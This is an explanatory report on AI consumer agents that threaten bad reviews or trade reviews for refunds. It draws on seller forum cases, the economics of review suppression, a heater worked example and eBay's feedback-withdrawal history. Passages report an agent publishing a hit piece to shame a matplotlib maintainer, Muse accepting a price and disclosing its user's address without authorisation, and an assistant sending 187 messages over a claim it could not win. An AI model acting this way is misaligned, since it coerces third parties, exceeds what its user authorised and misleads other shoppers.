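# Bad-review threats and refund-for-removal deals by AI agents acting for consumers

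## What are review threats and refund-for-removal deals?

Online reviews give buyers some leverage over sellers. In a *review threat*, a buyer tells a seller that they will post a negative review unless the seller pays or does something else. In a *refund-for-removal deal*, the buyer deletes, changes or withholds a review in return for a refund or other payment. Buyers and sellers were doing both by hand well before 2026. A *consumer agent*, an AI system that acts for a buyer, can now write the complaint, phone the seller, negotiate the refund and post the review.

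Suppose that someone buys an $80 space heater online. It fails after a week, and the seller refuses a refund. The buyer turns to a consumer agent, becoming its *user* (the person it acts for), and tells it to get the money back. The agent could leave reviews out of it altogether and keep asking, or dispute the charge with the user's bank. If it does bring a review into the conversation, it has roughly these moves:

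| Move | In the heater case | Is the review true? | Is the money owed? | Is silence part of the bargain? | Who proposes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, and review regardless | The agent asks for $80 and posts an honest review whatever the answer | Yes | Yes | No | Buyer |
| Announce a review | The agent also tells the seller that an honest review will follow | Yes | Yes | No | Buyer |
| Make the review conditional | The agent writes that the review will appear only if the seller refuses | Yes | Yes | By implication | Buyer |
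| Offer silence before posting | The seller pays $80 and the user never posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either side |
| Offer deletion after posting | The seller pays $80 and the user takes the review down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either side |
| Offer an update | The review stays up and the user adds how the seller resolved the complaint | Yes | Yes | No | Either side |
| Threaten a false review | The agent threatens to write that the heater caught fire | No | Yes | Yes | Buyer |
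| Demand more than is owed | The agent wants $200 to hold back an honest review | Yes | Only $80 of it | Yes | Buyer |

The conditional review, the false review and the inflated demand are all review threats, because whether the review appears depends on the seller's answer. In a refund-for-removal deal, the seller pays for a review to be withheld or deleted. An announcement is harder to classify, because a seller who reads that a review "will follow" may well take it as a threat. Only the agent's later conduct shows which it was. If the review still appears after the seller has paid, it was an announcement. An update can also become a deal, if the user adds two stars or removes the sentence about the refusal in exchange for the seller's $80.

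### What separates the moves

A *truthful review* reports the buyer's real experience accurately, whatever its rating. If a heater died in a week, a one-star review saying so is truthful, but one that invents a fire is not. Some sellers' accounts are harder to classify. *Buyer Left False Review Claiming "Expired Product"*, a post on Amazon's European seller forum, describes a buyer who called the goods expired and wanted a full refund without returning them. The seller replied that the date on the goods was the date of manufacture. The buyer may have lied or misread the label. In the comments under RetailWire's *Amazon may have a different kind of review problem on its hands* (2021), a merchant recalled a warehouse that had swapped the labels on large and small products, after which customers wrote of "bait and switch". They had received the wrong size but were wrong to think it was deliberate.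 A consumer agent usually has only the user's description to go on, so it can pass on a mistake as easily as a lie.

Whether the seller owes the money is a separate matter. The heater's buyer honestly believes that the seller owes the $80, and this belief, called a *claim of right*, can separate hard bargaining from extortion. A demand for $200 would need a further basis, such as damage the heater caused. Even a valid claim has conditions. In *Review Extortion*, another post on the European forum, Seller_toP3nL5zuCfTz describes offering a free return and a full refund to a buyer who reported a defective item. The buyer wanted to keep the item as well as get the refund, and threatened a one-star review otherwise. The two sides agreed on the refund but disagreed about who should keep the product.

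Deleting a review also affects other shoppers. If the seller pays the $80 only in exchange for deletion, the user gets no more than from a refund that leaves the review up, but the next shopper no longer sees that the heater failed and sees a higher average rating. An updated review can report both the failure and the refund. Raj Shroff, a consultant on RetailWire's panel, had seen buyers update their reviews after a seller replaced an item for free or sent an improved version, and thought this was the way to win customers back. Another panellist, Shep Hyken, argued that a visible reply and fix sometimes serve a seller better than removal. Both were giving opinions and cited no sales figures.

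The last difference is who proposes the trade, which affects who is under pressure. An agent that writes "refund or one star" is applying the pressure itself, while one that receives an unsolicited email offering $80 to delete a review must decide how to respond. US law also has no single rule that settles all eight moves. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on reviews does not itself ban paying a customer to remove a truthful review.

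### Offers from sellers, threats from buyers

In March 2021 Katherine Scott, a New Yorker, bought a $10 oil sprayer on Amazon with a 4.5-star average from nearly 1,000 reviews. It squirted a stream of oil instead of a mist, and she left a negative review. According to Fox Business' *When Amazon customers leave negative reviews, some sellers hunt them down*, the text of a Wall Street Journal column from that August, she got an email a week later from someone who claimed to work in the brand's customer service. The sender offered a full refund, hoped that she would "reconsider deleting comments", and warned that the emails would continue until she replied.

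Scott asked for the refund and kept the review. The next day a second representative refused the refund, called a bad review "a fatal blow to us", and offered her $20 to delete it. Another plea came within hours. The first email had offered a refund and made a polite request about the review, and Scott had taken the two as separate. The second email made clear that she would get money only if she deleted the review. The seller described the $20 as an expression of gratitude, but the sprayer had cost $10, so at least half of the money was payment for deleting the review.

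Scott complained to Amazon in April and again in July. The listing disappeared only after the columnist asked Amazon for comment, though Amazon's spokesman said the company's own processes had caught the problem. Amazon forbids sellers to ask for negative reviews to be removed. It also hides buyers' email addresses from sellers on orders that it ships itself. Scott suspected that the seller got hers through a card in the packaging, which promised a free cooking thermometer and led her to enter her email address and order number.

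Other buyers had similar experiences. The seller of a $17 finger splint contacted Ben Hendin of Tulsa four times, raising its offer to $40 if he deleted his review. The columnist also found at least a dozen other kitchen sprayer buyers who wrote in their reviews that sellers had pressed them to revise a low rating, including one who reported offers of $20 to $30. That count must be low, because the columnist couldn't find reviews that buyers had deleted for money.

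In *How to Address Review Extortion?*, a thread on Amazon's Canadian forum, Seller_C6EDEq9O6hq29 described a buyer who demanded a 50% refund without grounds and threatened a negative review. The seller refused, reported the message and received a one-star rating, which Amazon later removed. In *Buyer Scam Alert*, on Amazon's Indian forum, the moderator SEAmod warned of an increase in buyers who lose a claim under Amazon's purchase guarantee and then threaten negative feedback unless the seller refunds them outside Amazon's system. The sellers' posts give only one side, with no reply from a buyer, and neither they nor the moderator's warning includes a figure for how often this happens.

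Sellers disagree about whether it is extortion for a buyer to warn them of a bad review. In the replies to *Review Extortion*, one person said that dissatisfied buyers have a right to leave a bad rating and that telling the seller beforehand isn't extortion. Another called the message a threat "plain and simple" and suggested mentioning the police. Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, applies the word to both buyers and sellers. The examples of extortion in its *Our House Rules* include a buyer who leaves a negative review to force a refund, even if the refund is warranted, and a seller who offers compensation for a positive review.

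The threats work because one bad rating can do real harm to a small seller. Amazon tracks an Order Defect Rate, the share of a seller's orders that end in negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a card chargeback, and a seller above 1 percent risks losing the right to sell (PPC Land, 2026). For a seller with 50 orders in the period Amazon measures, one bad rating makes a rate of 2 percent. The seller would need at least 100 orders for one bad rating not to push it over the limit. The rate counts feedback on the seller, which Amazon keeps separate from product reviews, but bad reviews can also hurt a new product. The merchant with the mislabelled boxes thought one or two negative comments could completely end a new product's sales.

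Amazon tells sellers threatened with a bad review to judge the complaint on its merits and pay nothing for the feedback, even if the buyer suggested the trade. One seller quoted by PPC Land objected that settling the complaint still amounts to paying the ransom. The objection has some force, since an $80 refund looks the same whether the seller pays it because the heater broke or because they fear the review. A buyer with a good claim also has a reason to leave out the threat, since including it gives the seller grounds to treat an honest complaint as a dishonest one.

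### What consumer agents can do in late 2026

A case similar to the heater example, but without the review, has already happened. After Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, Bob Lindsey, a retiree in Houston, gave it access to his inbox. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that Muse found that shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale at the same store. Lindsey asked for a price match, and the store refused. When he asked Muse what to do next, it suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception. He pasted it in, and the store refunded $54.11. This is one anecdote, but a better-worded request was enough to change the store's decision.

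Lindsey sent that message himself, but he let Muse make phone calls on its own. It cancelled one subscription and negotiated a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year. In November, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* that Meta had since opened calling to every paying US subscriber, from $20 a month. Google's Call for Me makes similar calls for owners of eligible Pixel phones, and Anthropic's Claude can place calls through outside services such as AgentPhone. Grok Bot waits on hold and negotiates bills. Its terms leave the user legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026).

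Other products are built to work on a task for days. Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026) lists OpenAI's Dots and ChatGPT Work alongside Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. A Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. Pine AI's main service is refund recovery, and the company claims a 93% success rate in negotiation.

AI agents can also post in public. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent responded by publishing an article attacking his character, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). An agent that can write and publish such an article could easily post a one-star review of a heater.

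Users also do not always know what their agent is offering. Matt Robb, a tech reviewer, let Muse handle messages from people who wanted to buy his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Muse accepted a lower price, sent out his address and told the buyer he was home, all in the first person from Robb's account. He says he authorised none of those decisions. An offer to trade over a review could therefore come from the buyer, the seller, or software that neither of them told to propose it. A seller who reads "I'll delete my review for $80" could not tell whether the offer came from the buyer or the buyer's agent.

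Automation also removes the effort that used to stop people from pursuing many small disputes. Megan Roszak, a San Francisco business owner quoted in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, used to give up on returns to online sellers because they were too annoying to pursue. Her agent, Fo, from the platform Wajo, got her $250 back. Consumer Reports' *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents* describes a test system that turns one spoken sentence, such as a grumble about hard-to-recycle packaging, into a complaint formatted for the company's support software. Its developers expected people to share experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

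That is mostly good for buyers with a fair claim, but it also means that nothing slows an agent down when the claim is hopeless. For *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI asked six assistants to recover a £350 train fare after the deadline for claims had passed, with simulated recipients answering their emails. One assistant, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, far more than a person would have had the patience to send.

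Some users want their agents to apply pressure. In Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Consider How Agentic AI Could Service Consumers*, one man in his twenties wished for "a little Karen", slang for a customer willing to make a scene. The travel site The Points Guy cautions that aggressive letters can rule out a goodwill settlement. Its ombudsman now sees many complaints that travellers wrote with AI.

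A person who threatens a bad review is deciding how to treat one seller, while the company behind a consumer agent influences, through training and instructions, how the agent tends to act in every such dispute. According to a Meta count reported by NPR, people in the United States and Canada created more than 10 million Muse agents in the product's first six weeks. If one in a hundred of those agents sent one message a year tying a review to a refund, sellers would receive 100,000 such messages a year from that product. Sellers could also use software to offer $20 to every buyer who leaves a one-star review, which would cost them little beyond the payments.

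## What do other consumers lose when a truthful review is traded away?

A review of a broken heater mostly helps people who are still choosing one. It is worth almost nothing to the user who wrote it, because they have already bought theirs. If the seller offers $80 to keep the review offline, both sides can come out ahead, as they would at almost any price below what the seller would lose in sales. The shoppers who would have read the review take no part in the negotiation, and neither the user nor the seller loses anything if one of them buys the heater without the warning.

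Economists call the harm a deal does to outsiders a *negative externality*. In their working paper *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied a close parallel in employment, contracts that stop workers from speaking about their employers. After three US states barred employers from using such contracts to conceal unlawful conduct, average ratings on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers, fell by about 5 percent. The contracts had therefore kept a warning from job seekers and made it harder for better employers to stand out. The same laws also strengthened workers' protection against retaliation, so the contracts may not account for the whole drop.

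### How reviews change what people buy

A missing review harms a shopper only if it changes what they do. In *Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information*, Reimers and Waldfogel distinguish between what buyers expect from a product before they pay and what they get out of it afterwards. Suppose one shopper would value the heater at $70 if she knew how often it fails. Good ratings make her think it is worth $95, so she pays $80 and ends up $10 worse off. Another shopper would value it at $100 even knowing the failure rate. He may be disappointed, but he would have bought it anyway, so he loses nothing from the missing review. The total loss from bad information is the sum of losses like hers.

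Reimers and Waldfogel tracked 21,546 editions of books on Amazon's US, Canadian and British sites during 2018. The same book can have different star ratings in different countries, which let them separate the effect of the stars from the appeal of the book. On average, a 10 percent higher star rating raised sales by about 6.3 percent. They then estimated consumer surplus, which is what purchases are worth to buyers minus what they pay. Star ratings added $35.83 million of surplus and professional reviews added $3.18 million, mainly because almost every book has stars and few get a newspaper review. Nearly all of the gain came from people buying better books instead of worse ones. These figures measure the value of having ratings at all, not the loss when some negative ratings are removed.

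Michael Luca of Harvard Business School found in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) that an extra star on the review site Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. He relied on the fact that Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, so two restaurants with nearly identical averages can show different ratings. If revenue jumps at the rounding point, the displayed rating must be the cause. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011), and ratings had no effect on chains. Diners presumably already know what to expect from a chain, whereas an unfamiliar heater brand on Amazon is more like an independent restaurant.

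Both studies deal with averages, but a refund-for-removal deal removes one review at a time. Varga and Albuquerque measured the effect of a single review in *The Impact of Negative Reviews on Online Search and Purchase Decisions*. They used two months of 2015 browsing data from a large British retailer that showed up to five reviews on each product page, newest first. Every new review pushed the oldest one onto a second page that few people opened, so shoppers who arrived at different times saw different reviews of the same product. Among shoppers who scrolled down to the reviews, having one negative review on the page instead of none cut the chance of a purchase by 41.8 percent. Only about a fifth of visitors scrolled that far, so overall demand fell by roughly 8.4 percent.

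The heater resembles the products for which this effect was strongest. Negative reviews hurt practical products, and they mattered when they described a malfunction or poor service, but not when they complained about colour or design. The comparison also matches what happens when a buyer deletes a one-star review from a page of this kind. An older review moves up to fill the space, and it is likely to be positive because 83 percent of the retailer's reviews had four or five stars.

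### Evidence from added praise

Most estimates of how much manipulated reviews harm shoppers come from studies of fake praise. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 10,000 people in the United Kingdom shopped on an imitation of Amazon for headphones, dash cams or cordless vacuum cleaners. Each person chose among five products at the same price and had a chance of winning the one they picked. The consumer group Which? had tested the products and labelled one a "Don't Buy", but the shoppers did not see the label. Inflating that product's star rating raised the share of people who chose it by 5.8 percentage points, or 55 percent. Adding fake written reviews raised the share by about another 6 points.

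The researchers also asked 1,000 other people what they would pay for each product if they had accurate information about it. They calculated from the answers that the inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Each extra star on the bad product cost about 3 cents per dollar by itself. A warning with tips on spotting fake reviews reduced the harm by 44 percent.

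On the real Amazon, sellers recruit fake reviewers in private Facebook groups and usually repay the purchase price once a five-star review is up. These payments are refunds too, but they buy a false review and leave any criticism in place. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) modeled the marketplace using about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews this way. They estimated the net loss to consumers at about $0.24, or 1 percent of the median purchase price. That is far below 12 percent, partly because prices can respond in the model. The typical honest seller cut its price by 6 cents to compete with products that looked better than they were, while the typical seller with fake reviews charged 23 cents more. In their 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to misled shoppers making worse purchases. General mistrust of ratings did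 less harm, because sellers who cannot stand out through their ratings compete harder on price.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the higher figure when it estimated the benefits of its review rule. *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) starts with sales in which reviews play a part: all $1.119 trillion of US online retail in 2023, plus a quarter of the revenue of restaurants, hotels and personal services. The FTC assumed that about 10 percent of products and businesses have some manipulated reviews and that shoppers lose 12 cents per dollar on those sales, which gives $17.52 billion a year. A more cautious estimate, which assumes that the manipulated products sold online are much cheaper than average, is $6.64 billion. Over ten years, the gain from better purchases is between $57 billion and $230 billion in present value, depending on the assumptions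 and the discount rate.

None of those dollar figures is an estimate of what refund-for-removal deals cost. The FTC noted that the 12-cent experiment did not include the suppression of negative reviews. It also did not estimate the benefits of the rule's ban on certain kinds of suppression, because it found too little quantitative research. The rule itself does not ban paying to remove truthful reviews. The FTC left that practice to Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

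### Evidence from removed criticism

*Review suppression* means preventing, removing or hiding reviews because they are negative. Newer work has started to fill the gap that the FTC described. In *Delete to Compete*, McAlvanah (2026), who works at the FTC, studied online retailers that had deleted nearly all one- to three-star reviews of their own products. The retailers used outside review-management services, supposedly to filter out profanity and off-topic comments. The FTC then forced them to display negative reviews, which let McAlvanah compare sales before and after the change for more than 100,000 product variants.

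McAlvanah found an effect on sales of 40 to 43 percent, and a larger one for low-quality products. Refunds also fell by 9 percent once the criticism was visible. The data do not include the reason for each refund, but one would expect a fall if shoppers had a better idea of what they were buying. He warns that these firms may have had the most to gain from hiding reviews, which would make the estimate too high for other sellers. He also followed them for only two to four months, so the full effect could be larger.

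Legal threats can also keep criticism off a review page. *Can Regulation Restore Authenticity?* examines TripAdvisor hotel reviews from before and after the Consumer Review Fairness Act, a US law of December 2016 that voids standard contract terms that restrict customers' reviews. It reports that reviews of US hotels became longer and more negative after the law passed. Ratings fell most at less reputable hotels and at hotels with stronger competition. If those hotels had been silencing guests more than other hotels had, earlier travellers were missing criticism of the hotels where they most needed it.

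Shoppers can examine a fake review and doubt it, but they can't examine one that has been deleted. *Manufactured opinions* compares adding praise with deleting reviews, using hotel occupancy data and laboratory experiments. Added praise made people more likely to buy but also aroused suspicion, which offset part of the effect. Deletion was harder to suspect. Beyond a certain point, though, more of either tactic reduced hotels' sales. A tip sheet like the one in the Akesson experiment would be of little help when a review has been deleted.

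For these reasons, the 12-cent figure is a poor guide to the cost of removal, and McAlvanah's result is a better one. But his result doesn't match refund-for-removal deals exactly, because the firms he studied deleted reviews from their own websites without paying the customers who wrote them. RetailWire's *What's fair vs. foul in managing negative reviews?* describes the internet as full of stories of refunds, gift cards and cash offered for deletion, but we can't tell from stories what share of reviews disappears this way.

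### Twenty-four missing reviews

Suppose 1,000 people buy the $80 heater and 10 percent of the heaters are defective. Five percent of the 900 satisfied buyers post five-star reviews, and 30 percent of the 100 buyers with defective heaters post one-star reviews, so the listing has 45 five-star and 30 one-star reviews. Consumer agents then trade away 24 of the 30 one-star reviews for refunds. The last row of the table adds a rival heater with a 2 percent defect rate, whose buyers post at the same rates and make no deals.

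| Listing | Five-star reviews | One-star reviews | Average | One-star share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fail, every review stays up | 45 | 30 | 3.4 | 40% |
| 10% fail, 24 reviews traded away | 45 | 6 | 4.5 | 12% |
| 2% fail, every review stays up | 49 | 6 | 4.6 | 11% |

The deals make it harder for shoppers to choose between products, which is mostly what they use ratings for. With every review in place, shoppers compare the heater's 3.4 stars with its rival's 4.6. After the deals they compare 4.5 with 4.6 and find six one-star reviews on each page, although the heater fails five times as often as its rival. The deals arguably make the heater's own listing more accurate. Unhappy buyers post more often than happy ones, so 40 percent of the original reviews have one star although only 10 percent of the heaters fail, and the deals cut that share to 12 percent. But the rival's unhappy buyers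 also post more often, so removing reviews from only one listing makes the comparison misleading.

Estimates of how many shoppers this would mislead vary widely. For a rise of about 1.1 stars, Luca's result implies 6 to 10 percent more revenue, and Reimers and Waldfogel's implies about 21 percent more sales. McAlvanah's effect was 40 to 43 percent. The studies covered restaurants, books, and shops that hid nearly all their criticism, so none is a perfect guide to heater sales. A middle assumption is that 200 of every 1,000 people who buy the failing heater would have bought the better one, at the same price, if the 24 reviews had stayed up.

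Those 200 people have 16 more failures than they would have had with the better heater. Suppose each failure costs the buyer $80 and takes up an hour of their time. The FTC values an hour of Americans' free time at $25.81, so the 16 failures cost about $1,690. The deals bring 24 users $80 each, or $1,920 in total. On these assumptions, buyers as a group gain about $230.

That result depends heavily on how many people the deals mislead and whether users had to give up their reviews to get refunds. If the deals mislead 400 people, as McAlvanah's estimate would suggest, the loss doubles to nearly $3,400. The calculation also counts all $1,920 as a gain from the deals, but some sellers would have paid after a firm request, and some banks would have reversed the charge. If half of the 24 users could have recovered their money with the review still up, the deals add only $960, and buyers as a group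 lose about $730.

The total also combines gains and losses that fall on different people, since the 24 people who got refunds are not the ones who bought the wrong heater. The failing heater's seller takes 200 sales from the better heater's seller. At a profit of $20 per heater, those sales bring in $4,000, so the seller could pay up to about $167 to remove each of the 24 reviews and still break even. That is more than twice the price of the heater. Similar arithmetic may explain why the seller of the $17 finger splint offered $40.

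### Can refunds do the work of reviews?

Refunds cost sellers money, which gives them another reason to fix a bad product. Later buyers may also have agents that can recover their $80. If all those agents succeeded, the only loss from the 16 extra failures would be the time involved, worth about $410.

The first part of this argument works if enough people get refunds. Suppose that a repair to the design costs $3 per heater and cuts the failure rate from 10 percent to 2 percent. With honest reviews and no refunds, the repair wins back the 200 lost sales and their $4,000 of profit, or $4 per heater over 1,000 heaters, so the seller makes the repair. When agents trade away 24 reviews, the seller keeps those sales without the repair. The repair then saves only about 19 refunds per 1,000 heaters, or roughly $1.50 per heater, so the seller doesn't make it. If every failure led to a refund, the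 repair would save $6.40 per heater, a stronger incentive than the reviews gave. The repair breaks even when a little under half of the people with failed heaters get refunds.

Refunds could therefore replace some of the pressure that reviews put on sellers, but only if they reach many more people than the few who would otherwise post. A seller that pays only for silence has no reason to refund that many. In the example, 76 of the 100 people whose heaters failed get nothing, though they chose the heater from the same misleading page as those who were paid. Most of the 76 never complained in public, and some may not have an agent or know that others were paid.

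It is unclear which shoppers would suffer most. In the experiments behind *Manufactured opinions*, manipulation influenced novices more than experienced shoppers, but Akesson and colleagues found that fake praise had larger effects on people who shopped online more often. Familiarity with online shopping may offer little protection.

A refund is the weakest substitute for a truthful review when a product is unsafe. A heater that overheats can start a fire before anyone asks for the $80 back, and the refund does not pay for the damage. Reviews can warn people about hazards in advance. In *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, Farronato and Zervas extracted comments about hygiene from Yelp reviews of New York restaurants. The reviews were most informative about problems that diners experience directly, such as pests and food at the wrong temperature, and the comments affected where people chose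 to eat. Buyers can also directly notice a smell of burning plastic. If the one buyer who noticed it accepts $80 to delete the review, the next buyer loses that warning, and an agent that is good at getting refunds cannot make up for the loss.

Even if the defect is harmless and an agent writes the emails, the later buyer still has to notice the fault, pack up the heater and spend a few cold days without one.

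### If every threat is credible

The argument about large numbers of agents is still theoretical. It starts from the fact that a person's threat to post a review is often weak. Once the seller has refused, writing the review takes effort and will not bring the money back. Many people give up, and sellers know it. In the example, 70 of the 100 people with failed heaters never post anything.

If every unhappy buyer can credibly threaten a bad review, other consumers could end up seeing no criticism of the seller at all. An agent can post in seconds at almost no cost, and if sellers learn that it always posts after a refusal, they have to take every threat seriously. The seller of the failing heater pays the $80 refund because one more bad review would cost it more, an average of $167 in lost profit in the example. The same reasoning applies to the next complainant. If it holds for all 100,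 the listing ends up with 45 five-star reviews and a perfect average. The average would have been 2.2 if all 100 agents had posted.

Two things would work against this outcome. First, a seller that pays everyone will attract demands from buyers whose heaters work. If 90 of the 900 satisfied buyers also demanded $80, they would add $7,200 to the bill, and the seller might refuse all demands and accept the bad reviews. Second, each extra bad review may do less harm as reviews accumulate, so a seller with many bad ones may stop paying. The nearest thing to a real test is eBay, which once let buyers and sellers agree to withdraw feedback.

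Shoppers could also learn that sellers pay to have critical reviews removed, and stop relying on high ratings. Removals would then be worth less to sellers, who would pay for fewer of them, and some criticism would come back. But honest sellers would lose in the meantime. Gandhi and colleagues found that Amazon shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products used them. Shoppers who cannot tell which sellers have paid for removals would have to discount every good rating, including the ones that sellers earned.

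Effortless posting could also make ratings much more informative. If agents posted honestly for all 1,000 buyers and nobody traded a review away, the failing heater would have 900 five-star and 100 one-star reviews. Its one-star share would be 10 percent, the same as its failure rate, and the better heater's would be 2 percent. Shoppers would no longer have to guess how much more often unhappy buyers post.

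## What happened when platforms let buyers and sellers bargain over feedback?

For about four years, eBay let its users cancel bad ratings by agreement. Its rating system had started in February 1996, a few months after the site's first auction. Buyers and sellers rated each other positive, neutral or negative, and anyone could read the results. A bad rating could hurt buyers too, because sellers could refuse to deal with them, and buyers who also sold things relied on the same record.

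Sellers could discourage criticism by waiting for the buyer's rating and answering a negative with a negative. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, describe buyers who held back negative ratings until late in the rating period, when the seller was less likely to retaliate. In January 2008 eBay said that sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers did, and that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback".

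Mutual feedback withdrawal, introduced in 2004, let a buyer and seller agree to cancel ratings. It was meant for cases where the seller had fixed the problem and both sides wanted to move on, but some sellers saw that they could also use it to bargain. In 2007 Frank Fortunato, writing for an e-commerce site, advised sellers with a negative rating to give the buyer a negative in return and only then phone them, because "it gives you leverage in further negotiations". A seller who did this could offer to withdraw one bad rating in exchange for the other, without refunding anything.

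*Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) used eBay's records of 573,567 sales from June 2007 in seven countries. Buyers' ratings were negative in 1.9 percent of cases. Four months later, about 16 percent of those negative ratings had disappeared, and for nearly 10 percent more, someone had started the withdrawal process without finishing it. Mutual withdrawal accounted for about 45 percent of all the feedback that disappeared. If that share also held for buyers' negative ratings, users had bargained away about 7 percent of all the negative ratings buyers left.

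Sellers followed Fortunato's advice, but it didn't help them. Those who had answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for withdrawal in 39 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for those who had left no rating. But the buyers they had retaliated against were less likely to agree. The researchers suspected that these buyers were too angry to give in, but couldn't confirm this because eBay's records didn't show what the two sides had said to each other or whether money had changed hands.

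### A market in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues tested how withdrawing ratings affected trading itself by having 248 people at the University of Cologne trade with each other over 60 rounds. In the two-sided markets, a buyer chose whether to pay 100 units of play money, and the seller chose the quality of the goods, from 0 to 100 percent. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller 1 unit and was worth 3 to the buyer. The two then rated each other, after which a buyer who hadn't paid could still do so and the seller could raise the quality. In half of the sessions, they could also vote to withdraw the ratings, and a withdrawal made both ratings positive.

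The one-sided markets were closer to Amazon. The buyer always paid, and only the buyer gave a rating and decided whether to withdraw it.

| Who rates | Can ratings be withdrawn? | Sales the buyer first rated negative | Sales still negative at the end | Quality first delivered | Quality at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | No | 26% | 26% | 43% | 43% |
| Both sides | Yes, if both agree | 71% | 29% | 33% | 38% |
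| Buyer only | No | 29% | 29% | 47% | 48% |
| Buyer only | Yes, by the buyer alone | 69% | 28% | 42% | 48% |

The option to withdraw ratings did the most damage where buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers delivered worse goods, and the share of buyers who paid up front fell from 80 to 57 percent. People gave each other negative ratings as bargaining chips and later withdrew many of them. By the end, the mix of good and bad ratings looked almost the same as in the markets without withdrawal, so a shopper who saw only the overall share of positive ratings could not have noticed that they had become less reliable. Sellers who had delivered quality below 40 percent still ended up with a positive rating 48 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without withdrawal.

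Many buyers resisted pressure to withdraw their ratings. Those who had paid mostly agreed to withdraw a rating only if the seller had improved the goods, even though refusing meant keeping a negative rating on their own record. Buyers who hadn't paid usually gave in once the seller had rated them badly. Consumer agents may not share the paying buyers' sense of grievance. An agent whose only goal is an $80 refund would have no reason to refuse a deal because the seller had behaved badly.

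In the one-sided markets, buyers learned to open with a bad rating. They rated 69 percent of sales negatively when they could withdraw the rating, compared with 29 percent when they couldn't, and many of the extra negative ratings went to sellers who had delivered fairly good quality. A consumer agent that posts one star and then offers to delete it is doing nearly the same thing. The tactic worked, since 72 percent of the sellers who got a negative rating raised their quality. Buyers then withdrew 59 percent of the negative ratings. Final quality was the same as in the market where buyers couldn't withdraw ratings, and the final ratings reflected it about as well.

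That is the best evidence for letting a buyer trade a review for a remedy, but it doesn't apply well to the heater case. Sellers in the laboratory remedied problems by improving the goods, whereas a refund leaves the heater defective. The players also couldn't pay for silence alone. And every laboratory buyer left a rating and could press for the same remedy, unlike most people with broken heaters.

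The published version, *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?* by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2018), likewise concludes that letting buyers and sellers withdraw feedback by mutual consent made disputes worse. *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets* by Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2023) reports a later experiment in which one side could withdraw feedback without the other's consent. This led to less gaming and more cooperation than mutual withdrawal did. Buyers on most review sites can already withdraw their own reviews, so the worst of what happened on eBay is unlikely to happen there. These experiments did not test the separate problem of paying a buyer to withdraw a review.

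### What eBay changed in 2008

In May 2008 eBay moved to one-sided feedback, barring sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating and abolishing mutual withdrawal. eBay said it wanted sellers to satisfy buyers "up front, not after an issue arises", and that withdrawal exposed buyers to unwelcome contact from sellers who wanted a rating changed. It soon brought back a limited version, which allowed a seller to send buyers up to five revision requests for every 1,000 ratings received. Under that cap, the seller in the earlier heater example could not have had 24 reviews withdrawn.

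eBay had already been looking for ways to let buyers speak more freely. In May 2007 it had added detailed seller ratings, which buyers gave in stars for things such as shipping speed and the accuracy of the description. Sellers saw only averages, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, who had advised eBay on its feedback rules, tested such redesigns in the laboratory. They report in *Engineering Trust* (2012) that changing how feedback flows through a system can make it more accurate and lead to more trust and more efficient trade. Their results support taking away the chance to retaliate, but they don't measure what happens when a seller offers money.

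Klein and colleagues used eBay's detailed ratings to measure the effect of the 2008 reform, because the reform did not change how those ratings worked. They followed about 15,000 users between July 2006 and July 2009. After May 2008 the average detailed rating rose by 0.058 stars from 4.706. Almost all sellers scored between 4.35 and 4.9, so this rise was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers with below-median ratings improved by 0.090 stars and the rest by 0.032.

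Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving eBay and concluded that sellers had started behaving better. An earlier sample of 470 negative comments suggests that this would not have been hard. Buyers had complained of poor communication in 43 percent of the comments and of items that never arrived in 38 percent. But Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, who studied the same reform in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share. On either account, buyers got better service once they could criticize sellers without being punished for it.

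It is impossible to say how much of the gain came from ending withdrawal deals, because eBay stopped retaliatory ratings at about the same time. The reform is better evidence of what happens when posting a bad review becomes less risky. eBay reduced that risk for buyers, and sellers responded by treating them better. Consumer agents could have the same effect, as long as the reviews they post stay up.

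### Airbnb's sealed reviews

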